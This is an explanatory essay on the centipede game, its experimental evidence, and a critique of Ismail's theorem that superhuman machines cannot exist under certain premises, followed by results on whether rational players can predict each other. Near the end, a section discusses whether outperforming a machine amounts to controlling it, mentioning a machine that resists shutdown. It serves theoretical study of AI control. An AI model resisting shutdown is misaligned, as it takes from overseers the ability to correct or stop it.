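| Second player stops at move 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

Each time a player continues, the total grows by 2. But if the other player stops at the next move, the player who continued earns 1 less than they would have by stopping.

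At move 6 the second player gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, and so stops. The first player expects this at move 5 and also stops, getting 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move. The second player stops at move 4 to get 6 instead of 5, the first player at move 3 to get 4 instead of 3, and the second player at move 2 to get 4 instead of 3. The first player therefore stops at move 1, getting 2 instead of 1. The game ends at once with payoffs of 2 and 1, although both players would have earned more if it had ended at move 3 or later.

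### What people do

People rarely play this way. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first experiment. In the four-move version, the first player could take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other, or pass. Each pass doubled both amounts, and if nobody took the money, the players ended with $6.40 and $1.60. Under backward induction, the first player should again take the money immediately.

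Only one of the 138 students took the money at every opportunity, and nine passed every time, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994), an account from the California Institute of Technology, where the experiments took place. Someone who took the 40 cents in all ten games would have earned $7, including $3 for turning up. One participant earned $75. According to the teaching site EconPort, 7 percent of four-move games ended at the first move, as did 1 percent of six-move games and 15 percent of games with higher stakes.

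McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that a few players are altruists. If you think your opponent might be one, passing early can earn you more even if you are selfish, and the temptation to take the money grows with the pot. A follow-up experiment cast doubt on this explanation. The total stayed constant and was evenly split at the start, so neither selfish players nor altruists had a reason to pass. More than half of the games still went beyond the first move, although all of them ended early. The researchers then turned to a model in which players make mistakes and expect others to make them.

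Another possibility is that people can't do backward induction. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, tested this with 206 chess players at two American tournaments. Each pair played a centipede game with growing payoffs and two rounds of "race to 100", in which players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. Race to 100 also rewards reasoning backwards, but only one player can win the prize, so kindness and trust hardly matter. In the version with numbers from 1 to 9, nearly 60 percent of the players found the solution. None of the players who solved the race perfectly stopped at the first move of the centipede game. Overall, 3.9 percent of the centipede games ended there.

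In an earlier experiment with chess players by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, however, 69 percent stopped at the first move, including all 26 grandmasters who had the chance. None of the 16 grandmasters who moved first in the experiment by Levitt and colleagues stopped there. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the earlier result is the exception. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed the experiments and found that people often cooperate in this game, except under certain extreme conditions. They think concern for others best explains this.

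*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also describes the departure from backward induction as widely replicated, across different game lengths, payoffs and groups of participants. In the paper's own experiment, the same people stopped later when they had to state in advance where they would stop than when they played move by move, although standard game theory treats the two procedures as equivalent. This makes it harder to give a single human average.

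### The proof

Suppose that all four premises hold and that H and M play the six-move game.

Ismail first needs the human average. He takes a figure from the review by Krockow and colleagues: in games whose total grows steadily, as it does here, the lowest average stopping point in any experiment was 40 percent of the way through. He calculates that in a game with *m* moves people must earn more than 0.8*m* − 0.5 on average, which is 4.3 for six moves. (The calculation overstates the average, a slip that a longer game would repair.)

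The machine therefore can't use the backward-induction solution. When it moved first, it would stop immediately and earn 2, well below 4.3.

It can't come close to that solution either. If the machine, as first player, stopped at move 1 with a probability above 0.75, its expected payoff would be below 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, even if it earned 8, the highest payoff in the game, every time it continued. This is less than 4.3, so the machine must continue at the first move with a probability of at least 0.25. With *m* moves, the two figures become 2 + 0.25*m* and 0.8*m* − 0.5, and the second is larger whenever *m* is above about 4.5. That is why Ismail requires at least six moves. In the 2022 version he set the human standard at *m*/2 and used longer games.

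By Access, H knows the machine's strategy, and by Rationality, H plays a best response to it, which can always be a pure strategy. The machine's strategy cannot also be a best response to H's, because the two strategies would then form a Nash equilibrium. In every Nash equilibrium of this game the first player stops at once, but the previous steps ruled that out. Ismail also appeals to Unpredictability here. On his reading, a machine that cannot predict H's strategy cannot fit its own strategy to it.

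The player who stops the game earns more than the other, by 1 if the first player stops and by 3 if the second does. Ismail concludes from this that a player who best-responds with a pure strategy earns more than the opponent. H would then earn more than M in both roles and so outperform it, which contradicts the second condition for being superhuman, that H outperforms M in no game.

Three simple machines illustrate the argument. In each case, H knows the machine's plan and plays a best response to it. Each score lists H's payoff first.

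| The machine's plan | H moves first | H moves second | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at every move | 2–1 | 1–2 | 3–3 |
| Stop only at its last move | 6–5 | 6–3 | 12–8 |
| Never stop | 8–7 | 8–5 | 16–12 |

Against the second machine, for instance, H stops one move before the machine would. Ismail's conclusion about best responses is correct for the last two rows, but it can fail when the machine randomizes, and the proof has an error in that case.

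The machine that always stops is never behind in this game, so only the third condition rules it out, because its earnings are too low. The machine that never stops earns 12 instead of 3, but it is not superhuman under Ismail's definition because H earns 16. Someone who cares only about the machine's own payoff could reasonably think it the better player. The theorem depends on requiring both that a superhuman machine be able to earn what people earn and that it never earn less than the person it faces.

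### Dropping one premise at a time

Ismail also argues that the theorem is tight, and he takes the premises in turn.

Without the Superhuman Machine premise, nothing restricts how the machine plays, so the other three premises are easy to satisfy. For example, the machine that never stops satisfies all three.

Without the Access assumption, H can only best-respond to a belief about the machine's strategy, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose H moves first and expects the machine never to stop, but the machine's strategy is to stop at move 2. H continues and earns 1, while the machine earns 4. Since H's rationality no longer guarantees success, Ismail concludes that the machine may be superhuman.

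A person who isn't rational may lose even if they know the machine's full strategy. The machine that stops only at its last move loses 12–8 to a best-responding person but wins 14–10 against someone who always continues.

Dropping Unpredictability is the most speculative case. The machine might then be able to program H's brain, predict exactly what H will do and best-respond. But H can still see the machine's strategy, so each player tries to outguess the other. Ismail says one of them could succeed, perhaps depending on the machine's computing power, and that nobody can rule out a machine that outperforms H in every game. In 2022 he supported this with another of his theorems, on whether players can both be rational and predict each other correctly.

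For the last three premises, Ismail argues that a superhuman machine might exist but doesn't describe one. This is weaker than the demonstration that Arrow's theorem is tight, which gives a complete example for each premise. He still recommends, based on his result, that governments control access to certain data about people and that selected researchers have access to work on superhuman machines.

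### The limitations Ismail admits

One limitation Ismail names is that his proof depends on a single game, the centipede, so the contradiction might be peculiar to it. He argues that the game is not a pathological case, since people have cooperated in it in many experiments despite the theory, and he expects that the proof could extend to other games where cooperation matters.

The model is also limited to one person and one machine, so it does not represent how several machines and several people could cooperate or come into conflict. Ismail proves the theorem only for games in which both players see every move. He thinks his definition of outperforming could cover games with hidden information if one counted only contests with enough repetitions, with the number depending on the game.

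## Is that theorem's proof sound, and is every premise needed?

The proof in Ismail's November 2023 preprint is not sound as written. It has a loose definition and a wrong number, both easy to fix. More seriously, one step fails when the machine randomizes. If the machine cannot randomize, the contradiction follows even without the Unpredictability premise, so the theorem is not tight. These checks are our own and cover only the preprint. The proof in the journal version may differ.

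### A definition that proves too much

Under Ismail's 2023 definition, one player can outperform the other by having a winning strategy, even without using it. In the centipede game, stopping at the first opportunity is such a strategy for the person against almost every machine.

Suppose the machine stops at once with probability *p* when it moves first. When the person moves first, they stop and lead 2–1. When the machine moves first, it leads 2–1 if it stops; if it continues, the person stops at move 2 and leads 4–1. The person's expected lead over the contest is 1 − *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 4(1 − *p*), which is positive unless *p* = 1. A machine with *p* = 1 earns only 2 when it moves first, which is less than the human average. So every machine either loses to this strategy or earns less than people do, and none is superhuman.

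This argument doesn't require the person to see the machine's strategy, to be rational, to be unpredictable, or even to play the winning strategy. The premise Superhuman Machine, as worded in 2023, therefore contradicts itself, and the contradiction remains whichever other premise is dropped.

The rest of this section uses the 2022 wording, which avoids this problem. A person who best-responds to the machine often continues, and under that wording a winning strategy counts only if they use it.

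### What people earn

If a centipede game of *m* moves ends at move *n*, the two players earn *n* + 0.5 each on average. If nobody stops, the formula still works with *n* = *m* + 1. If people stop on average at least 0.4 (Ismail's figure) of the way through the game, they earn at least 0.4*m* + 0.5 each on average.

Ismail has 0.8*m* − 0.5 instead. The slip seems to come from applying his payoff formulas, which count only a player's own moves, to a figure that counts both players' moves. The first player's second move, for example, is move 3 of the game.

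The proof requires the human average to exceed the most the machine could earn if it moved first and stopped immediately three-quarters of the time. With the corrected average, this condition holds only if the game is longer.

| Moves in the game | Human average, Ismail's formula | Human average, corrected | Most the machine could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
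| 10 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The corrected inequality, 2 + 0.25*m* < 0.4*m* + 0.5, holds only for games with more than ten moves. The proof can use a centipede game of any length, so the correction doesn't invalidate it.

The three-in-four threshold is also stricter than necessary. It comes from requiring the person to be ahead even in the game where the machine moves first. If the person ends that game whenever the machine doesn't stop at once, their expected lead is 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.75. But the person also leads by 1 in the game where they move first, so their expected lead over the whole contest is positive for any *p* below 1.

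The observation behind the numbers, that people seldom stop at once when the total is growing, is well supported. In *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016) had people choose their stopping points in 16 centipede games without learning any results along the way. In most of the games, only about 10 percent stopped at the first move. When the total stayed constant or shrank, participants played much as backward induction predicts. Iriberri and colleagues attribute most of the departures from that prediction to mistakes and limited reasoning about the other player. They attribute hardly any to concern for others, the explanation Krockow and colleagues favour. This disagreement does not affect the theorem, because the human average depends on what people earn, not on why they play as they do.

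A further problem is that the proof compares the human average over both roles with the machine's earnings as first player alone. Averaging the machine's earnings over both roles too would remove the contradiction in the centipede game. For example, a machine could stop at once when it moves first, but only at its last move when it moves second. In the six-move game it could earn 2 and 8, an average of 5. With *m* moves it could average *m*/2 + 2, which always exceeds 0.4*m* + 0.5. A best-responding person ties with it, 7–7.

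The proof's own reading of "superhuman" doesn't work for every game either. If a game pays the first player 10 and the second player 0 whatever they do, the human average is 5. No machine can earn 5 as second player, so no machine could be superhuman. Comparing the machine with people in the same role is fairer, and the checks below use that comparison. First players in the centipede game earn at worst one less than the number of the move at which it ends, so they average at least 0.4*m* − 1. That is more than 2 if the game has at least eight moves, so a machine that always stops at once when it moves first still earns too little to be superhuman.

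### A machine that randomizes

The player who stops the centipede game earns more than the other player, so Ismail's conclusion that a best-responding player earns more follows only if that player is the one who stops. Against a machine with a pure strategy, a best-responding person stops first, one move before the machine would. Against a machine that randomizes, the person may do better by continuing and risking that the machine stops first.

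Suppose the person can stop now and earn *x*. If they continue and the machine stops at the next move, they earn *x* − 1. If the machine also continues, they can earn *x* + 2, either by stopping at their next turn or, if no moves are left, by reaching the end. The exception is the second player's last move, where continuing always earns *x* − 1. If the machine stops with probability *q*, continuing for one more turn earns *x* + 2 − 3*q* on average, which is more than *x* whenever *q* is below 2/3. The person therefore has a reason to continue even when the machine is more likely than not to stop, for example with probability 0.6.

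In the six-move game, the machine that stops only at its last move loses. If it stops there with probability 0.6 instead, it wins. If it randomizes at its last two moves, it wins by more and is ahead in both roles. In the scores below, the person's payoff comes first.

| The machine's plan | Person moves first | Person moves second | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for certain at its last move | 6–5 | 6–3 | 12–8 |
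| Stop with probability 0.6 at its last move | 6.2–7.6 | 6.2–5.6 | 12.4–13.2 |
| Stop with probability 0.6 at each of its last two moves | 4.28–6.64 | 4.28–4.64 | 8.56–11.28 |

The last row can be checked by starting with the person, who moves first. The machine continues at move 2, so the person can stop at move 3 and earn 4. If they plan to stop at move 5, they earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. If they never stop, they earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8) = 4.28, their best result. The machine then earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7) = 6.64.

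When the person moves second, they earn 4 by stopping at move 2, 4.2 by stopping at move 4, 4.28 by stopping at move 6, and 4.12 by never stopping. The person therefore waits until move 6, and the machine earns 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5) = 4.64.

In both roles, this machine earns more than even Ismail's overstated human average of 4.3. Longer games don't help the proof. If the machine continues until its last two moves and then stops with probability 0.6 at each, every extra move adds 1 to each player's payoff. With 12 moves, the person earns 10.28 in each role, and the machine earns 10.64 moving first and 12.64 moving second.

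In the game that the proof relies on, a rational person can know the machine's strategy, be free to choose any reply, and still earn less than the machine. The machine gains by committing to a strategy that the person can see.

The person could have finished ahead of the machine in the middle row by stopping one move before its last move, which wins 12–8, as it does against the pure machine. But this earns the person 12 instead of 12.4, and Rationality requires them to take the larger amount, although someone who cared only about the margin would prefer the 12–8.

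This competitive motive may be common. Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016), in *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, ran two experiments in which people played 20 rounds for money, with a new anonymous partner each time. Participants who weren't prompted towards any particular goal behaved much like those prompted to compete. Replacing Rationality with competitiveness would restore a contradiction, but a different one from Ismail's. Access would become redundant, because a competitive person can stop at every opportunity and lead by 4(1 − *p*) without seeing the machine's strategy.

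### Could another game rescue the theorem?

The counterexample shows that the proof fails, but the theorem may still be true, because the person might outperform every eligible machine in some other game. In that game, a player using backward induction would have to earn less than people do. Otherwise the machine could use backward induction and tie, at least if no player values two outcomes equally.

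One candidate is a two-player game in which the first player can keep, which gives both players $1, or trust. If the first player trusts, the second can share, which gives both $2, or grab, which gives the first player nothing and the second $2.01.

Suppose the machine trusts with probability *r* when it moves first. A person who maximizes their own payoff grabs for the extra cent, and leads by 2.01*r* on average. When the machine moves second and shares with probability *q*, the person trusts only if 2*q* is at least 1. The machine then grabs with probability 1 − *q*, which is at most 1/2, so it leads by at most 2.01 × 1/2 on average in this role. Over the contest, the person is therefore ahead on average whenever *r* is above 1/2.

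How much human first players earn determines whether the machine must trust that often. As first player, the machine can earn at most 1 + *r* dollars, which requires a partner who always shares. If human first players earn more than $1.50 on average, the machine can match them only with *r* above one half, and so the person outperforms it. The theorem would then hold, even for machines that randomize.

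Even if every human first player trusted, they would earn that much on average only if more than three quarters of human second players shared. That is plausible when grabbing gains only a cent, but not certain. Pulford and colleagues cite questionnaire results from several countries that classed about 57 percent of people as cooperative, 27 percent as individualistic and 16 percent as competitive. If everyone outside the cooperative group grabbed, human first players would average no more than about $1.14. It is therefore an open question whether this game or any other rescues the theorem, though an experiment could help to answer it for this game.

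### Does the proof use Unpredictability?

The proof of Ismail's theorem is more secure if the machine may not randomize. If the machine moves first and plans to stop at some later move, the person stops one move earlier and leads by 3. If the machine plans never to stop, the person stops at the last move and also leads by 3. When the person moves first, they lead by 1, either by stopping just before the machine would or by reaching the end. The person therefore leads by 4 over the whole contest. The exception is a machine that stops at once when it moves first, but such a machine earns less than people do.

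The same reasoning works if the machine randomizes but the person can see its random draws in advance. If the machine stops at once with probability *p*, the person's expected lead is 4(1 − *p*). The person might be able to see the draws if the machine's randomness came from an ordinary program and the person could run a copy with the same starting number. Knowing only the probabilities is not enough, and the machines that stop with probability 0.6 are counterexamples. So the theorem depends on exactly what Access includes. Ismail's definition requires only that the person know the strategy, which may be mixed.

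This version of the proof uses Superhuman Machine, Access and Rationality, but not Unpredictability. Ismail appeals to Unpredictability to conclude that the machine's strategy is not a best response to the person's, but his argument from Nash equilibrium is enough to prove that. The appeal to Unpredictability is also invalid, because a machine can happen to choose a best response without predicting anything.

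The contradiction therefore still follows without Unpredictability. That premise is redundant, like the premise that Ann is left-handed in the coin theorem, so the theorem is not tight.

Ismail argues to the contrary that the machine might outguess the person. But under Access and Rationality, the person knows the machine's strategy and best-responds to it, so the machine can't gain by outguessing them. A machine that plays a pure strategy falls behind in the centipede game however well it predicts the person's reply. If it makes the person choose something worse than a best response, that also violates Rationality.

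Such a machine also could not outperform the person in every game, although Ismail says nobody can rule this out and King's College London repeats the claim in its account of the research. A person who knows how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe never loses, even if the machine predicts every move.

In 2022 Ismail also cited his own result that two players cannot in general both be rational and predict each other correctly, and applied it to centipede games. Taken at face value, the application is wrong, because if both players plan to stop at every move, each can predict the other correctly while best-responding.

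The unpredictability premise is hard to interpret in a way that makes it useful. If it means only that the person is free to defy the machine's prediction, it changes nothing, because a rational person can have that freedom and never use it. If it means that the machine can't predict the person, it may conflict with the other premises about the person. Suppose the person knows the machine's strategy, always best-responds, and has only one best response. A machine that knows the person is rational and informed can then work out what they will do.

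The theorem therefore does not support Ismail's recommendation that governments control access to certain data about people, or his 2022 proposal to strictly regulate the digital cloning of human brains. There may be other good reasons for such rules.

### Are Access and Rationality needed?

Access is also redundant if we take Ismail's definition of rationality literally. Ismail defines a rational person as someone who chooses a best response to the machine's actual strategy, whatever it is, so such a person behaves as if they had access even if nobody has granted it. When Ismail drops Access in the argument for tightness, the definition changes without acknowledgment, and the person best-responds to a belief that may be wrong.

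The second definition is better. Under it, Rationality means best-responding to one's belief about the machine's strategy, and Access means that this belief is correct, so each premise assumes something the other doesn't. Ismail says only that a superhuman machine may exist if one of them is dropped, but a complete example can be constructed.

Suppose the person is an optimist who, in each role of every game, expects the machine to help them reach the role's highest payoff, and best-responds to that expectation. Suppose also that the machine happens to use the same strategies as the person. Every contest then ends in a tie, because both players earn the same payoff when they play the same role. The machine could also earn at least the human average in each role, since that average cannot exceed the role's highest payoff.

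A superhuman machine must also do better than the person in at least one game, so suppose the machine and the person play differently in one game. The first player can stay out, which gives both players 0, or go in. If the first player goes in, the second can accommodate, which gives the first player 2 and the second 1, or fight, which gives each −1. When the person moves first, the person stays out, wrongly expecting the machine to fight. When the machine moves first, it goes in and the person accommodates. The machine wins 2–1 over the two rounds, and its strategy allows it to earn the highest payoff in either role.

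This machine is superhuman, and the person best-responds to their beliefs and remains free to play otherwise, so only Access fails. The same example also works without Rationality if the person knows the machine's strategies but ignores them and plays as before. Without Superhuman Machine, any machine can serve as the example.

The example uses only pure strategies, so it fits the version of the theorem that forbids randomizing. That version has three premises, Superhuman Machine, Access and Rationality, and all three are necessary for the contradiction. It is a smaller result than the one Ismail announced.

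### Being ahead is not control

Under the repaired theorem, if a machine can't randomize, a rational person sees its strategy, and the machine could earn what people earn, then the person finishes ahead of it in at least one kind of contest. King's College London puts the original result more strongly, saying that an artificial general intelligence "cannot exist" if the three premises about the person hold. This is true only under Ismail's definition of such a system. The machine that never stops in the centipede game isn't superhuman in his sense, but it might still be better than anyone at chess, engineering or persuasion. The same program could even count as superhuman against a person who can't see its strategy but not against one who can, although its abilities are the same.

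The theorem implies even less about control. Either player can stop in the centipede game, but stopping only ends the game and does not switch the machine off. After losing 16–12, the machine that never stops keeps its 12 and is still running. The person can't correct it before the next game, because Access lets them read its strategy but not change it.

Control doesn't require being ahead, either: people can close a chess program that always beats them.

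The theorem's conclusion is only that there is some game in which the person outperforms the machine. It need not apply to a struggle over control, even if that struggle is itself a game with payoffs for keeping or losing control. The centipede game, in which both players gain by continuing, has little in common with an attempt to shut down a machine that resists. Even in a game about shutdown, outperforming the machine might be worth little, since a person who ends with −99 against the machine's −100 has outperformed it.

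Comparing the two payoffs also requires a common unit, such as dollars or points. If payoffs represent what each player wants, their units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of the machine's payoffs by ten would not change its choices, but it could change which player outperformed the other. It would not affect whether a person can switch the machine off.

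## What happens when one player can read or predict the other?

Two of Ismail's premises, Access and Unpredictability, concern who can know what the other player will do. Other theorems address this directly. Some show that rational players may be unable to predict each other, while others show that a player can gain from being read.

### Can two rational players both predict correctly?

In 2022 Ismail supported the premise of Unpredictability with another impossibility theorem of his own, about players who choose at the same moment. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, uses three conditions:

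- **Subjective rationality:** each player best-responds to a belief about what the others will do.
- **Correct beliefs:** each player's belief turns out to match the others' actual strategies.
- **Objective rationality:** each player chooses whatever earns the most given everything they know.

The theorem is that the players cannot, in general, all know that everyone meets these conditions. The game below has the same structure as the one in Ismail's proof, but its numbers are illustrative. Ann's payoff comes first.

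| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays up | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Ann plays down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Ann knows that Bob will predict her correctly and best-respond. If she plays down, he will play left and she will get 2. If she plays up, he will play right and she will get 3. Objective rationality therefore rules out playing down with certainty. But down earns her 1 more than up whatever Bob does, so subjective rationality requires her to play down with certainty.

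Battle of the Sexes has the same problem. Each player counts on the other to predict their choice and follow it, so each goes to their own favourite place and they miss each other.

In two-player zero-sum games, the conditions can all hold at once. Bob's best reply to any strategy of Ann's is also the worst reply for her, so the most she can earn against an opponent who predicts her strategy is the most she can guarantee. The same holds for Bob, and two strategies that each give the best possible guarantee are best responses to each other. In matching pennies, for example, the conditions hold when both players toss a fair coin.

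Equilibrium play in zero-sum games can be justified with even weaker assumptions. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) derives it for almost all such games from two conditions. A player's plausible actions must all be best responses to the same belief, and they must stay plausible when the players discard implausible ones. These conditions determine which actions the players might use, but not how often they use them.

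Ismail's theorem leaves room for two rational players to predict each other correctly. In the game above, Ann can play down and Bob can play left. Both then predict correctly and best-respond, and each can know this about the other, as Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem on Nash equilibrium allows. The contradiction in Ismail's theorem arises because, under objective rationality, Ann reasons as if Bob's choice would follow hers. That would be right if his prediction were guaranteed to be correct whatever she did. If it only happens to be correct, Bob would still play left when she switched to up, and she would earn only 1. The theorem therefore shows that a player can't always treat the other's choice both as fixed and as following their own.

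*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) drops the assumption that the opponent's choice is fixed. Its players predict each other correctly in every possible case, so if one had chosen differently, the other would have too. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

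Fourny's method repeatedly removes every outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees 1, so the method first removes the outcomes where either player gets 0. Of the two outcomes left, cooperating guarantees 2, so the method removes mutual defection and the players cooperate. When a solution exists, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. But some games have no solution, and the method does not allow mixed strategies or ties between payoffs.

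### Learning to predict from experience

Even where correct predictions are possible, players may not learn to make them by playing the same game many times and observing each other. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that players can fail to do so whatever learning method they use.

In one example, A and B play matching pennies every day for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. A prediction counts as good if it is close to the probability with which the other player intends to show heads.

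Suppose each player cares only about today's treat. As in the coin theorem, if both players predict each other well, they cannot both make definite choices that are best responses, so at least one must randomize. A rational player randomizes only if both sides are worth exactly the same to them.

Say B expects heads from A with probability 0.127. Writing *u* for how much B values each result, B is indifferent only if

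0.127 *u*(buy a cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink a coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy a shake).

On any day, B could have reached only finitely many predictions, one for each possible history of play. But B's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy one of these equations exactly is zero. Therefore, on every day at least one player predicts badly.

The proof for players who also care about the future is much harder, because they might use patterns of play that involve no randomizing. The theorem has four premises:

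1. The underlying game is a two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions with positive probability.
2. Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, once and for all, from a continuous range. Players know their own payoffs but not the other's.
3. Both players are perfectly rational, and they value later payoffs less than earlier ones.
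4. They base their predictions only on the actions they observe.

If the added amounts are small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their predictions shrinks to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

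The theorem allows two kinds of prediction. First, an outside observer may find regularities. For example, if both players in matching pennies best-respond to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. Second, the theorem implies only that at least one player fails to learn to predict the other, so a machine might learn to predict a person who never learns to predict it.

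John Nachbar had already found a conflict between predicting and best-responding that does not depend on hidden payoffs. In Nachbar's 1996 version of the argument, each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game and updates them by Bayes' rule. Each player also has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as those that a short program can carry out. Nachbar then asks for three things:

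- **Prediction:** if both players use conventional strategies, each learns to predict the other.
- **Optimization:** each player has a best response that is itself conventional.
- **Neutrality:** the conventional sets do not favour equilibrium in advance. They do not depend on the payoffs, they treat both players alike, and they include trivial variants of their members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every conventional strategy that randomizes, they also include a pure one that it might happen to imitate.

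No beliefs satisfy all three conditions if neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative) and both are impatient enough. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and Battle of the Sexes, the result holds however patient the players are.

The reason is easiest to see in matching pennies. Suppose one of Ann's best responses is a conventional pure strategy. Bob has a strategy that beats it in every round, and by neutrality one such strategy is also conventional. If Ann could learn to predict that strategy, she would stop losing to it, so her original strategy would not be a best response. Nachbar (1997) summarizes the result in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* as each player choosing a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

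In Nachbar's example, Ann and Bob each believe that the other will always show heads, always show tails or toss a fair coin every time, and they give each possibility some weight. A best response for Ann is to watch the first round and then keep showing whichever side Bob showed. A best response for Bob is to keep showing the opposite of Ann's first side. If both open with heads, Ann stays with heads, Bob switches to tails, and Ann loses every round from then on. But she has no reason to change, because she has now seen both sides from Bob, and the fair coin is the only one of her three possibilities that fits.

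*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the theorem to a larger class of games. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues in response that the prediction premise is stronger than necessary, because players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every conventional strategy, for play to approach equilibrium. This weaker premise is consistent with the others in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players gain by matching each other.

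### A grain of truth

Both impossibility theorems are responses to a positive result. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Under this condition, known as a grain of truth, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

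Some sets of strategies satisfy the condition easily. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the dates, one of the player's best responses has the same form, such as defecting one round before the other is likely to. Each player's actual strategy is therefore among those the other considered possible.

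This set of strategies violates Nachbar's neutrality premise because it is suited to one particular game. In the example with three strategies for matching pennies, tossing a fair coin is a best response only for a player who gives no weight to the opponent using either of the other two. The players would therefore have to start with the equilibrium beliefs that learning was supposed to explain.

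A larger set that works for many games has to deal with an infinite regress. If Ann's program predicts Bob by running his program, and Bob's program predicts Ann by running hers, neither finishes. Reflective oracles are a theoretical device for avoiding this. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above some value *p*, even when the program itself consults the oracle. Its answer is correct unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

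Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program will show heads with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gives the same answer, it will be wrong. But if it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program shows heads exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Randomizing avoids the contradiction, as it does when Ann and Bob toss coins.

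*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. A follow-up that Leike and Taylor co-wrote, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), reports that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. The set contains every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, along with best responses to beliefs about the whole set. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium.

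Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who do not know which game they are in. These players use Thompson sampling, in which each picks one hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. The probability that a player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches one. Strict best-responding would not be enough, because a player might wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous and so never discover the mistake.

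These results violate a different premise of each impossibility theorem. They drop the part of Nachbar's neutrality condition that requires every randomizing strategy to have a pure counterpart in the set. A strategy with an oracle can defeat each deterministic program in turn, so no pure strategy in the set can imitate it throughout the game. They also drop the continuous range of payoffs in Foster and Young's theorem. The players consider only countably many possibilities, and the oracle can adjust the probabilities so that heads and tails are worth exactly the same.

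The strategies are only limit-computable, which means that a program can get closer and closer to the right answer without anyone knowing how close it is. All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The theorems establish that mutual prediction is logically possible for a rich set of strategies, but they give no reason to expect a particular person and machine to achieve it.

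### When being read is an advantage

In Ismail's proof, the machine is at a disadvantage because the person can read its strategy. But being readable is not always a disadvantage. The machine that defeats the proof by randomizing is one example, and the game of Chicken is a simpler one. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In each pair of payoffs, the machine's is listed first.

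| | Person swerves | Person goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Machine swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Machine goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player can predict what the other will do. If the person swerves with probability *q*, the machine's expected payoff is 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* if it swerves and 3*q* if it goes straight. These are equal when *q* = 1/2. The game is symmetric, so there is an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time and earns 1.5 on average.

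If the machine commits to going straight and the person can see this, the person gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. A rational person swerves, and the machine earns 3. The person has full access to the machine's strategy and best-responds to it, but gets less than the 1.5 they would expect in the mixed equilibrium. If the person could make it known that they were not looking, the machine would lose its reason to commit.

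The machine's advantage comes from committing first. If the person commits first to going straight, the machine does best to swerve and the person gets the 3. If both commit to going straight before either sees the other's commitment, both get 0. The machine also gets 0 if the person stubbornly refuses to swerve.

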